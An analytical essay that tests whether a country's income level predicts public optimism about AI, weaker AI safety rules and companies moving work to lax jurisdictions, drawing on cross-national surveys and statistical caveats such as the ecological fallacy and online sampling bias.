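# Whether national development levels predict divergent AI safety regulation and regulatory arbitrage

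## The argument and the terms it depends on

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) across borders, but most of the rules for it are national. Those rules differ between countries, and so do people's feelings about AI. A common argument is that national wealth explains both differences. According to this argument, people in poorer countries hope to gain more from AI, so they will ask for fewer limits on it. Their governments will agree, and companies will move their riskier work to wherever the limits are weakest. If this is right, a country's income helps predict its future AI laws, and global inequality makes AI's worst dangers harder to manage.

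Most writers defend only a piece of this. The whole argument needs five premises:

1. People in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI than people in richer countries.
2. Differences in economic security and in value priorities explain that gap.
3. Public optimism leads governments to regulate AI more weakly.
4. Companies move activities to the countries with weaker rules.
5. The resulting gaps between countries obstruct agreement on frontier risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control.

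Evidence for one premise is rarely evidence for the next. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all are true at about 33 percent. The conclusion could still be true if a premise is false, because rich governments can disagree about frontier risks regardless of public optimism elsewhere.

### A medical chatbot in two countries

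Suppose a company launches a medical chatbot in a rich country and a poor one. Premise 1 implies that people in the poor country are more likely to expect it to do good. Analysts often assert this pattern. *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes emerging and developing economies as more optimistic than advanced ones, and the Economics Observatory, a British economic research website, calls richer countries consistently more pessimistic. The premise would be doubtful if surveys that reached whole populations showed no such gap, or if the ranking of countries changed with the wording of the question.

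Premise 2 attributes the greater enthusiasm of the poor country's patients to their circumstances and priorities. The nearest doctor may be a day's travel away, and they may rank economic growth above privacy. In theory, insecurity could make people more or less enthusiastic, because a nurse with no savings has more to gain from a free medical adviser but also more to lose if the clinic replaces her with it. The premise would be weaker if insecure people turned out to be no more hopeful than their secure neighbours, or if another explanation proved better. *WEIRD Institutions and Consumers Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 31 Countries* (Howell, 2025) suggests that people who live under corrupt or erratic officials may prefer the precision of an algorithm. The Economics Observatory reports other explanations: poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up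 for missing skills, their workers may have less experience of information technology and so be less aware of its dangers, and the service jobs that AI automates are more common in rich countries.

Premise 3 links public opinion to law. In the example, public enthusiasm leads the poor country's health ministry to let the chatbot go on sale without the tests that the rich country requires. The Economics Observatory similarly presents the European Union's AI Act as public caution turned into regulation. But a patient can expect a great deal from a chatbot and still want the ministry to test it first, as many people do with medicines. Evidence that hopeful publics want strict rules, or that hopeful countries have strict laws, would count against the premise. A weak law in a hopeful country is limited evidence for the premise, since the ministry may have nobody to write or enforce a stronger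 one.

Next, the company moves its development work to the poor country to avoid the rich country's safety audits. Tshilidzi Marwala warns of this in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), comparing AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. Premise 4 fails if companies mostly stay and comply, or if they move for engineers and electricity. It also fails if the rich country's rules cover every chatbot sold there, wherever the company built it, because moving then gains the company nothing.

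Finally, diplomats propose a treaty that would require safety tests of the general-purpose model underneath the chatbot, and the poor country, which now hosts the company, refuses to sign. Marwala bases premise 5 on trust, arguing that governments may hesitate to adopt technology from regimes they consider lax, which slows cooperation. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, also expects efforts to harmonise rules to struggle, but because governments compete for the lead in AI and have different interests at stake. Those obstacles can arise even between countries with the same income. Both agreements that rich and poor countries join and deadlock among equally rich countries would be evidence against premise 5.

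### Development level, economic security and value priorities

Development level means a country's income per person. Researchers usually measure it in one of two ways: as gross domestic product (GDP) per capita adjusted for local prices, or by the income groups of the World Bank, the international development lender. The Bank re-sorts the world's economies every July by gross national income (GNI) per person. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the thresholds that apply until the end of June 2027:

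| Income group | GNI per person in 2025, US dollars |
|---|---|
| Low | 1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle | 1,176 to 4,635 |
| Upper-middle | 4,636 to 14,375 |
| High | more than 14,375 |

GDP and GNI figures are not interchangeable, because GDP counts what people produce inside a country's borders, while GNI counts what its residents earn, including income from assets abroad. The Bank also converts currencies at market exchange rates, smoothed over three years. Adjusting for local prices gives higher figures for most poor countries, because rent and haircuts cost less there. A country with a GDP per person of $15,000 after that adjustment may therefore be well below the high-income threshold.

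The lines between income groups are administrative. The World Bank's *How are the income group thresholds updated?* dates the present system to 1989, when the Bank set the high-income benchmark at $6,000 in 1987 prices, which put every country that earlier lists had called "industrial" into the top group. The Bank has adjusted the benchmark for inflation since then. A country can cross a line without any change in its politics, and sometimes with little change in its economy. Six countries moved up in July 2026, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes two of the moves largely to revised statistics. Jordan's statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. Togo's economy grew, but the decisive change was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7 percent and so raised income per head.

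Income per person is also an average, so it does not show how income is distributed within a country. The World Bank's *Why use GNI per capita to classify economies into income groupings?* acknowledges this and adds that the figure does not directly measure development or welfare, though it often correlates with life expectancy, child mortality and school enrolment.

Economic security, by contrast, is how secure a person's income, job and access to basic needs are. A civil servant in the poor country may have more of it than a delivery rider in the rich one. National income is therefore a crude proxy for economic security, and testing premise 2 requires data on individuals.

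Value priorities are what people put first when goals conflict, for example whether they put growth and order ahead of autonomy and self-expression. Many researchers take them from the long-running international World Values Survey, which places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Modernization theory holds that such values shift as countries grow richer, but a country's values and income are still separate measurements, and either could affect opinions of AI without the other.

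### AI optimism

AI optimism is a favourable expectation of AI's effects, as measured by a stated survey question. The definition includes the question because different questions can give different results. In September 2026, two surveys, each covering 37 countries, appeared within a week of each other. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) stressed pessimism about jobs and inequality, while *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. Both headlines can be right, because one person may expect the medical chatbot to help more patients than it harms, feel uneasy about using it, and think it will put nurses out of work. That person would count as an optimist in a survey about benefits and drawbacks but as a pessimist in one about jobs.

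### AI safety regulation

AI safety regulation means binding rules that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It is one part of AI law. The AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, list safety alongside inclusivity, fairness, transparency and accountability. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, includes privacy, competition and non-discrimination among governments' shared aims.

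The chatbot could fall under several kinds of rule at once. Privacy law governs what the company does with patients' records. Discrimination law applies if the chatbot's advice is worse for one ethnic group, and content law applies if a government forbids it to discuss abortion. A medical regulator may demand proof that it does not recommend dangerous doses. That is a safety rule, but it covers only one product in one use.

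Safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, apply instead to the developer of the model on which the chatbot runs. They might require tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, protection of the model against theft, or reports of serious incidents. The danger they address does not depend on the medical use and would not stop at the border of the country that hosts the developer. A government can be strict about patients' records and have no frontier rules, or the reverse. So "poorer countries regulate AI less" is several claims, and only the one about frontier rules bears directly on premise 5.

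### Regulatory arbitrage

Lawyers disagree about how much the term "regulatory arbitrage" covers. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that some use it for every kind of legal avoidance, which encourages the view that all regulation is futile. A narrow definition suits premise 4 better: placing an activity in one jurisdiction to avoid the rules of another. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, adds a useful condition, that the transactions being compared must be economically equivalent but differ in regulatory cost.

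Regulatory arbitrage differs from ordinary investment in its motive. If the company trains its chatbot in the poor country because electricity is cheap there, and would have done so under identical laws, weak regulation did not attract it. In practice, motives are mixed. Elizabeth Pollman points out in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) that a company can rarely choose a single law without also taking on the workers, capital and other laws that come with it. Where companies can choose a single law, arbitrage is easier and may not require a physical move. Pollman gives the example of Facebook, which changed its terms of service to move responsibility for 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters, where privacy law was looser.

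Withholding a product differs from relocating work. If the company declines to launch in the rich country because the tests cost too much, it gives up those customers but moves nothing elsewhere. The decision shows that rules affect business, but it is not evidence that work moves to countries with weak rules. If the company was going to launch in the poor country anyway, that launch does not become arbitrage just because the rich country has to wait. Premise 4 also does not require governments to loosen their rules to attract companies, as they do in theories of regulatory competition, because companies could exploit differences that arose for other reasons.

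### What comparisons between countries can show

Much of the evidence on these premises consists of correlations between countries, which need not hold between the people inside them. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 United States census. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have lower illiteracy rates (a correlation of −0.526 across the 48 states), but foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (+0.118). This happened because immigrants had tended to settle in states where more of the native-born could read.

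Robinson also derived the general relation. Applied to income and optimism, it reads:

r(people) = a · b · r(countries) + √(1 − a²) · √(1 − b²) · r(within)

Here a² is the share of variation in personal income that lies between countries, b² is the same share for optimism, and r(within) is the average correlation inside countries. In an invented example, half the variation in income lies between countries, but only a tenth of the variation in optimism does. Richer countries are much less optimistic (a correlation of −0.7), while better-off people within each country are a little more optimistic (+0.2). The two terms nearly cancel, so the correlation across everyone is about −0.02. The poor country could be far keener on the medical chatbot even though better-off people are its keenest users in both countries. Inferring from the national averages that hardship makes people more optimistic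 would get the relationship within countries backwards.

Another difficulty is that there are few countries to compare, and each contributes only one figure for national income, however many people answer a survey. Bryan and Jenkins, in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, simulated surveys with different numbers of countries. They concluded that researchers need at least 25 countries to estimate the effect of a national characteristic in a simple model, at least 30 when the outcome is a yes or no, and more for more complicated models. With fewer, researchers will too often find an effect that does not exist. Rich countries also tend to be older and to have larger bureaucracies and more office workers, and researchers cannot separate the effects of all these with only a few dozen countries.

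Neighbouring countries and former colonies resemble one another, so countries are not independent cases. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reanalysed twelve published correlations involving economic development or cultural values, controlling for geographic closeness and related languages. With these controls, half of the correlations were compatible with no association. In their simulations of strongly clustered data, ordinary regressions produced false positives up to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

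"Predicts" can mean "correlates with" or "causes". *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) separates models that test a causal theory from models that forecast new cases, and shows that a wrong theory can sometimes forecast better than the right one. Income might forecast AI law well without causing it, if rich countries happen to have more officials and officials write laws. A correlation would be enough for the chatbot company trying to guess which ministries will demand tests next year, but a diplomat who hopes that economic growth will bring stricter rules needs the causal claim to be true.

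## Are people in poorer countries more optimistic about AI?

The evidence on premise 1 conflicts. In recent online polls, people in Asia and Latin America are more hopeful about AI than people in Europe and North America. But in a 2021 poll that covered many more poor countries, people were most hopeful in East Asia and northern Europe and least hopeful in Africa. Much of the conflict arises because the surveys cover different countries, reach different people within them and use different questions.

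### Surveys that find more optimism in poorer countries

The best-known evidence for greater optimism in poorer countries comes from the AI Monitor, a yearly online survey by the polling company Ipsos. The fifth edition covers 32 countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to feel excited about products that use it, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. Across all the countries, 49 percent of respondents thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental harm and 39 percent disagreed. Disagreement was more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

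Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives more detail on the 2025 Ipsos survey. Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025, asking whether they agreed with statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence". Of these adults, 59 percent agreed that such products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent agreed that they felt nervous about them. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. In most North American and European countries, respondents were less excited and more nervous. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 percent expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People can expect a profound change and dread it, but in these four countries excitement was also more common than nervousness.

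These comparisons are between regions, but premise 1 is about income. The Economics Observatory compared optimism about AI with GDP per person, using the Ipsos figures from the previous year's AI Index. In every country with a GDP per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries, such as the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands, were all richer than that. Singapore was the exception, as it was both rich and strongly optimistic. The Economics Observatory also cites a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which workers in more developed countries had lower expectations of AI's economic effects.

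The $36,000 line is high, around the income of Malaysia or Chile, and the World Bank classes Chile as high-income. So the finding separates the richest countries from all the others. It does not show that optimism keeps rising as countries get poorer, and Ipsos could hardly have tested that because its 2025 edition included no low-income country. India was the poorest country included, and South Africa was the only African one.

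Within countries, better-off workers reported more benefit from AI on at least one measure in the 2026 edition. In high-income households, 70 percent of workers said that AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 60 percent in middle-income households and 54 percent in low-income ones.

### The World Risk Poll

The polling company Gallup runs the World Risk Poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In 2021 its interviewers reached 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. They described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own, and asked whether it would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), 39 percent of people worldwide answered "mostly help" and 28 percent "mostly harm". Another 30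 percent had no opinion or did not know. The regions differed widely:

| Region | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57 | 13 |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48 | 27 |
| Southern Europe | 44 | 35 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43 | 26 |
| Eastern Europe | 38 | 27 |
| Northern America | 33 | 34 |
| Central Asia | 33 | 28 |
| Southeastern Asia | 33 | 27 |
| Middle East | 32 | 32 |
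| Southern Asia | 31 | 36 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 30 | 34 |
| Central and Western Africa | 30 | 37 |
| Southern Africa | 24 | 37 |
| Northern Africa | 23 | 33 |
| Eastern Africa | 22 | 51 |

This is nearly the opposite of premise 1. Nine of the ten countries where hope most exceeded fear were rich, including South Korea (where 70 percent expected AI to "mostly help" and 15 percent to "mostly harm"), Japan (62 and 13) and Finland (67 and 19). The tenth was China (56 and 13). In Tanzania, 62 percent of people expected mostly harm, as did 57 percent in both Kenya and Uganda.

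The result is less dramatic when people are grouped by their country's income level. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35 percent of people in low-income countries and 34 percent in lower-middle-income countries expected AI to do mostly harm. Both figures are above the world's 28 percent, but China's large, unworried population lowers the world figure, and both are almost the same as the figures for Southern Europe and Northern America. The regions of Africa and Southern Asia differed more clearly from Europe in the share of people who expected AI to help, which was lower than Europe's.

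The Foundation suggests that people in countries that develop a technology expect to share in the wealth it creates, while late adopters are only customers. It also found that 32 percent of people who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48 percent of everyone else. Education and internet access did not account for this difference. Among people with both internet access and post-secondary education, the figures were 47 and 64 percent. Religion may therefore explain part of the pessimism in poorer countries, which tend to be more religious, and in the United States, where only 32 percent expected AI to mostly help.

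The first World Risk Poll, in 2019, gave nearly the same world totals as the 2021 poll. In the countries that took part both times, 40 percent of people in 2019 expected AI to mostly help and 30 percent expected it to mostly harm, so the pandemic did not produce the 2021 totals. But both polls predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Before then, few people anywhere had talked with an AI system that could write an essay or explain a diagnosis.

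### Newer surveys by Pew and Gallup

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that more people were concerned than excited. In the median country, according to IT-Online, 34 percent were mainly concerned, 16 percent were mainly excited and 42 percent felt both equally.

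Worry about AI did not closely follow national income. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the five most worried countries, which were Brazil and the much richer United States, Australia, Italy and Greece (Pew Research Center, 2025). South Korea, a rich country, had the lowest share at 16 percent, and the next lowest mentioned in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) was India's 19 percent. The Economics Observatory also places Israel and Nigeria among the four least worried countries, and observes that these four have less in common than the most worried countries do.

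Low concern about AI also doesn't necessarily mean high optimism. No country had more than three in ten adults who were mainly excited. More than half of South Koreans must therefore have felt equally concerned and excited or given no clear answer.

Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries supports premise 1 more clearly. It compares high-income with middle-income countries but leaves out low-income ones. Lippert reports that concerns about AI are especially widespread in the high-income countries. People there are also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026).

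Age probably accounts for some of the gap, since rich countries usually have older populations. In every country in Pew's 2025 survey, people over 50 were more likely to be concerned than people under 35. In Britain the figures were 46 and 31 percent, according to the Economics Observatory. For example, if over-50s made up half of the adults in one country and a fifth in another, and were 15 points more likely than younger adults to be concerned in both, age alone would make the first country about 4.5 points more concerned. That could change a country's place in a ranking, but it is far less than the 30-point difference between the United States and India.

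The other 37-country survey of September 2026, which Diego-Rosell reported, is by Gallup and Microsoft and will eventually cover 140 countries. It measures people's emotions towards AI, their awareness, use and trust, and the effects they expect. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

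*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) cites a Gallup scientist who said that worry about AI seems to be "uniquely Western". The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta, all rich countries, rank near the top for worry. However, Gallup did not yet have results for Germany or France, and Egypt and Palestine do not fit the pattern because they are neither rich nor Western. The scientist suggested that people already under great stress may carry it over into their feelings about AI, in which case the answers partly measure that stress. GZERO Media (2026) describes a similar divide in another 2026 poll, in which people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic.

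Experience with AI does not easily explain the gap in optimism between poorer and richer countries. Gallup found that positive feelings were more common in countries where more people used AI, and that people who used it more often generally trusted it more. Yet Stanford HAI reports that AI use across the whole population is higher in richer countries, so if use alone made people hopeful, those countries should be more optimistic. Gallup's survey cannot show whether use creates trust or trust leads to use, and some people felt positive about AI while doubting its answers.

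Press reports differ on how many people in the survey use AI. Gault writes that 43 percent used it daily in the median country. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a news agency report in a Paraguayan newspaper, gives 57 percent as the average share who had never used it. The two figures add up to 100, so the 43 percent is probably the share who had used AI at least once. Either way, many of the people who reported good feelings about AI had never used it.

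### Jobs and particular uses

Optimism about AI in general may not extend to its effect on jobs. According to the Pew Research Center, 71 percent of adults in the United States expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs in both years. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that the United States was the third most pessimistic of the 37 nations in Pew's survey on this question.

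Stanford HAI describes a different result, from an Ipsos survey that asked whether AI was more likely to create jobs or eliminate them. More than 60 percent of people expected AI to create jobs in Nigeria, Mexico and India, but also in Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. About two-thirds of people in the United States and Canada expected it to eliminate jobs. The optimistic countries range from fairly poor to very rich, and none is in Europe.

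People in poorer countries can, however, be more worried than people in richer ones about AI taking jobs. The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration between national research institutes, asked people in 29 countries how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed the answers of about 42,000 adults. On average across the countries, about 60 percent were worried. The share ranged from about 43 percent in Finland to about 82 percent in the Philippines, one of the poorest countries in the survey, and was 68 percent in the United States.

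These results are compatible with Pew's, because Pew asked what people expected to happen to the number of jobs, while the social survey measured how worried they were. Someone in Finland may expect AI to eliminate many jobs without worrying about it.

Respondents in the Philippines were also the most uneasy about the two other uses of AI in the survey, driverless cars and surgery by robots. Respondents in Japan and South Korea, which are much richer, were consistently more comfortable with both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI. But the national institutes collected their data at different times between late 2022 and early 2026 and used different methods, so small differences between countries mean little.

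Bautista and colleagues also found that only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes lies between countries, while the rest lies between people in the same country. (The invented example of Robinson's formula in the previous section assumed 10 percent.) Even if national income explained every difference between the 29 countries, it would account for at most about 7 percent of the variation in individual opinion. Someone's nationality is therefore a poor guide to their attitude to AI, though national differences still matter because governments answer to whole populations.

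### Who answers an online survey

Ipsos recruits its respondents online, so in poorer countries it may miss a large part of the population, and those people may feel differently about AI. This is less of a problem in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online.

Here is a hypothetical example. In a poor country, 40 percent of adults are online, and 75 percent of them are favourable to AI. Only 45 percent of the other adults are favourable. The true national figure is:

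0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 45% = 57%

Even an online panel that represents internet users perfectly reports 75 percent. The 18-point error equals the share of people who are offline (0.6) multiplied by the difference in opinion between people who are online and people who are offline (30 points). Surveying more internet users does not reduce this error.

In a hypothetical rich country, 95 percent of adults are online, and 62 percent of those online view AI favourably, compared with 50 percent of those offline. The true share across all adults is 61.4 percent, and an online panel would show 62 percent. Online panels would therefore put the poor country 13 points ahead of the rich one, when it is actually about 4 points behind.

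The World Risk Poll gives some idea of how large the error might be. In 2021, 44 percent of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28 percent of people without it, a difference of 16 points. Only 22 percent of people in low-income countries had used the internet in the previous month, compared with 41 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 76 percent in upper-middle-income ones. If the 16-point difference held within every country, an online panel would have overstated the share of people expecting AI to mostly help by about 12 points in low-income countries, 9 points in lower-middle-income ones and 4 points in upper-middle-income ones.

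Those estimates could be wrong in either direction. People with internet access are concentrated in countries such as South Korea and Finland, where hope was high overall, so the difference within a typical country may be smaller than 16 points. People who join survey panels may also differ from other internet users. Stanford HAI warns that in an online survey of workers by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians as a whole. That survey found the most regular use of AI at work in emerging economies, while data on whole populations show more use in richer countries. Its researchers say the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, but those controls can't account for the views of people who never go online.

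Sampling alone probably does not explain why the World Risk Poll and Ipsos disagree. In Eastern Africa, 29 percent of people had used the internet in the previous month. The same calculation raises the share there who expect AI to mostly help from 22 to about 33 percent, still far below the 48 percent in Northern and Western Europe. Also, most of the poorer countries that Ipsos covers are upper-middle-income, where the estimated error is small.

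Newer results from Pew and Gallup also show much of the greatest worry in rich Western countries. Both organisations draw probability samples and interview people face to face in many poorer countries, so the gap in the Ipsos results is unlikely to be only an artefact of online sampling, though its size may be.

### People with no opinion

People who have never heard of AI can distort comparisons between countries even when the samples are perfectly representative. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 14 percent of adults had heard nothing about AI. Awareness was strongly correlated with national income, so poorer countries tended to have more respondents who had never heard of it.

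Including or excluding people with no opinion can greatly change a comparison between countries, as it does for Finland and Iceland. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 67 percent of Finns expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48 percent of Icelanders. But 36 percent of Icelanders had no opinion or did not know, compared with 14 percent of Finns. Among people who chose help or harm, 78 percent in Finland and 77 percent in Iceland chose help, so the 19-point gap almost disappears.

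When many people in a poor country have no opinion about AI, fewer say that it will help and fewer say that it worries them. The country can therefore look pessimistic if a pollster reports only the first figure, or optimistic if the pollster reports only the second. This may partly explain Pew's low figure for concern in India.

This explanation cannot explain everything, because more than half of all respondents in Eastern Africa expected mostly harm. It also does not explain the difference between people with and without internet access. Among respondents who answered help or harm, 63 percent of those with access expected help, compared with 47 percent of those without, which is the same 16-point difference as before.

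### What the questions ask

The surveys also measure different attitudes. The World Risk Poll asks how thinking machines will affect a whole country over 20 years. Ipsos asks about products and services, which may make people think of a translation app or a photo filter. Pew asks about emotions, and Gallup about emotions and effects.

Latin America's results show how much question wording could matter. In the World Risk Poll, Latin Americans were slightly more likely to expect AI to harm than to help. In the Ipsos survey, they are among the most likely to see more benefits than drawbacks. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI. The surveys also differ in dates and samples, so wording may not be the only reason the results vary, but one person could give all three answers without contradiction.

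The answer options also affect the results. Ipsos lets people agree both that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous. In 2026 the two groups were almost equal in size, and many people were in both. Pew asks which feeling is stronger, and many people choose neither. A country where most people have strong mixed feelings will therefore score high on excitement in the Ipsos survey and low in Pew's.

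### Changes since ChatGPT

Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in opinion. In Ipsos figures reported by Stanford HAI, the share of people who felt nervous about AI products rose from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Ipsos says attitudes have shifted little since then. Yet the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 52 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2025.

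Between 2022 and 2025, agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain, though it remained below the levels in parts of Asia and Latin America. These increases make it harder to argue that ChatGPT simply made hopeful Europeans pessimistic. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country, while excitement rose by only 2. If these changes continue, the gap that premise 1 describes will narrow. Nobody can track the older pattern over these years in the same way, because the World Risk Poll and the Ipsos survey used different questions and mostly different countries.

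The World Risk Poll found Europe hopeful about AI, but the newer probability samples do not. It is less clear whether they would repeat the poll's finding that Africa is fearful. Nigeria was among the least worried countries in Pew's 2025 survey, but the World Risk Poll found the most fear in Eastern Africa, which includes several of the world's poorest countries.

### How far premise 1 holds

The premise that people in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI holds in a limited form. On general questions about hope and worry, people in many middle-income countries are now more positive about AI than people in rich Western ones. This pattern appears in surveys with different sampling methods.

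A country's level of development is a much weaker guide to its optimism about AI. South Korea and Singapore are rich, yet South Koreans worry little and Singaporeans are strongly optimistic. Brazilians were as worried as Italians in 2025. Whether a country is Western might predict its mood better than how rich it is, but neither would have predicted the gap in worry about jobs between Finland and Greece, where worry was near the top of the range.

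There is almost no current evidence that people in low-income countries are more optimistic about AI. The broadest evidence about these countries is still the 2021 poll, which suggests the opposite and predates the technology that most people now mean by AI. Gallup's survey could answer the question once it covers the remaining hundred or so countries.

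## Economic security as an explanation of the gap

Economic insecurity could make people hopeful about AI, because they have much to gain from it, or fearful of it, because they can least afford to lose a job. A South African participant in a Gallup study expressed both, saying AI could "very easily replace me" but could also make the world better for everybody. Premise 2 holds only if the hope outweighs the fear, and most of the evidence suggests the opposite. Within countries, people with less money and education tend to be less positive about AI, and people in poorer countries worry more about their own jobs. Personal insecurity therefore doesn't explain well why many middle-income countries are optimistic about AI.

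### Hope among Claude users

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives the most detailed account of people's hopes for AI in poorer countries. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview about AI. 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude interviewed them, asking what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways they would not want.

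Claude also rated the sentiment towards AI in each transcript on a scale from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted a score of 5 or more as positive. By this measure 67 percent of interviewees were positive. The average for "negative sentiment" was 33 percent, so that category apparently includes neutral transcripts too. It was less common in poorer regions:

| Region | Interviewees (approx.) | Negative sentiment (%) | Concerned about jobs and the economy (%) |
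|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6 | 22.5 |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 35.5 | 24.3 |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5 | 24.6 |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5 | 21.9 |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Central Asia | under 1,000 | 31.1 | 15.9 |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8 | 21.5 |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 30.6 | 18.2 |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 29.2 | 19.9 |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3 | 19.3 |
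| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3 | 18.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2 | 18.2 |

The range is narrow, with 11.4 points between Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa, and at least 60 percent of interviewees in every country were positive.

Concern about jobs and the economy predicted sentiment better than any other concern. The two also tend to be high in the same regions, with a correlation of about 0.73 across the twelve. But this concern can explain only part of the regional gap. Western Europeans raised it 4.3 points more often than sub-Saharan Africans, so even if it turned everyone who raised it from positive to negative, it would account for only 4.3 points of the gap between them. The other 7 points must come from something else, such as other worries or how strongly people feel about their jobs.

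Interviewees' answers about what they wanted from AI give some support to the idea that people are hopeful about it because they have much to gain. Those in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South and Central Asia were more likely than others to want help starting a business, often because they could not raise money or hire staff. In Central Asia 14 percent mainly wanted help with learning, and in South Asia 13 percent did, compared with 8 percent worldwide. Many mentioned a shortage of teachers. However, interviewees in East Asia, which includes Japan and South Korea, were the most likely to want financial independence.

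Entrepreneurs, small business owners and other independent workers were also more than three times as likely as employees of institutions to report real economic gains from AI (47 percent compared with 14). Independent workers usually have less security than salaried ones, and they make up more of the workforce in poorer countries, which could be one reason for the hope there. But some independent workers had also lost work to AI. Among freelancers in creative jobs, 23 percent had already benefited economically and 17 percent said AI had made their position more precarious.

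These results describe active Claude users, who had already found AI worth using. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears. Both choices make the answers more positive everywhere, but interviewing only active users may affect the results from poor countries most. A Claude user in Uganda is probably much better educated and better off than most Ugandans, while a Claude user in Canada is less unusual. The interviews therefore cannot show what the least secure people in poor countries think. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may account for some of the enthusiasm.

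### National income and workers' expectations

The Economics Observatory describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that is closer to premise 2, because it concerns AI's economic effects. Workers in more developed countries were less hopeful about these effects. But the study compares levels of national development, so it does not show whether insecure workers are more hopeful than secure ones in the same country. A sample of workers also leaves out the unemployed, who are among the least secure.

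The study offers three explanations, and only the hope of modernising industry resembles the idea that people are hopeful because they have much to gain. The other two, awareness of risk and the kinds of jobs that AI automates, do not depend on economic security. The Economics Observatory calls all three hard to test.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern using pay. Across 37 countries, the average salary of senior professionals in 2022 had a correlation of −0.44 with optimism about AI in 2025, so salaries account for about 19 percent of the variation in optimism between countries. The estimate is also imprecise because it covers so few countries. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.67 to −0.14. The optimism figures come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, whose online sample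 in Nigeria was unrepresentative.

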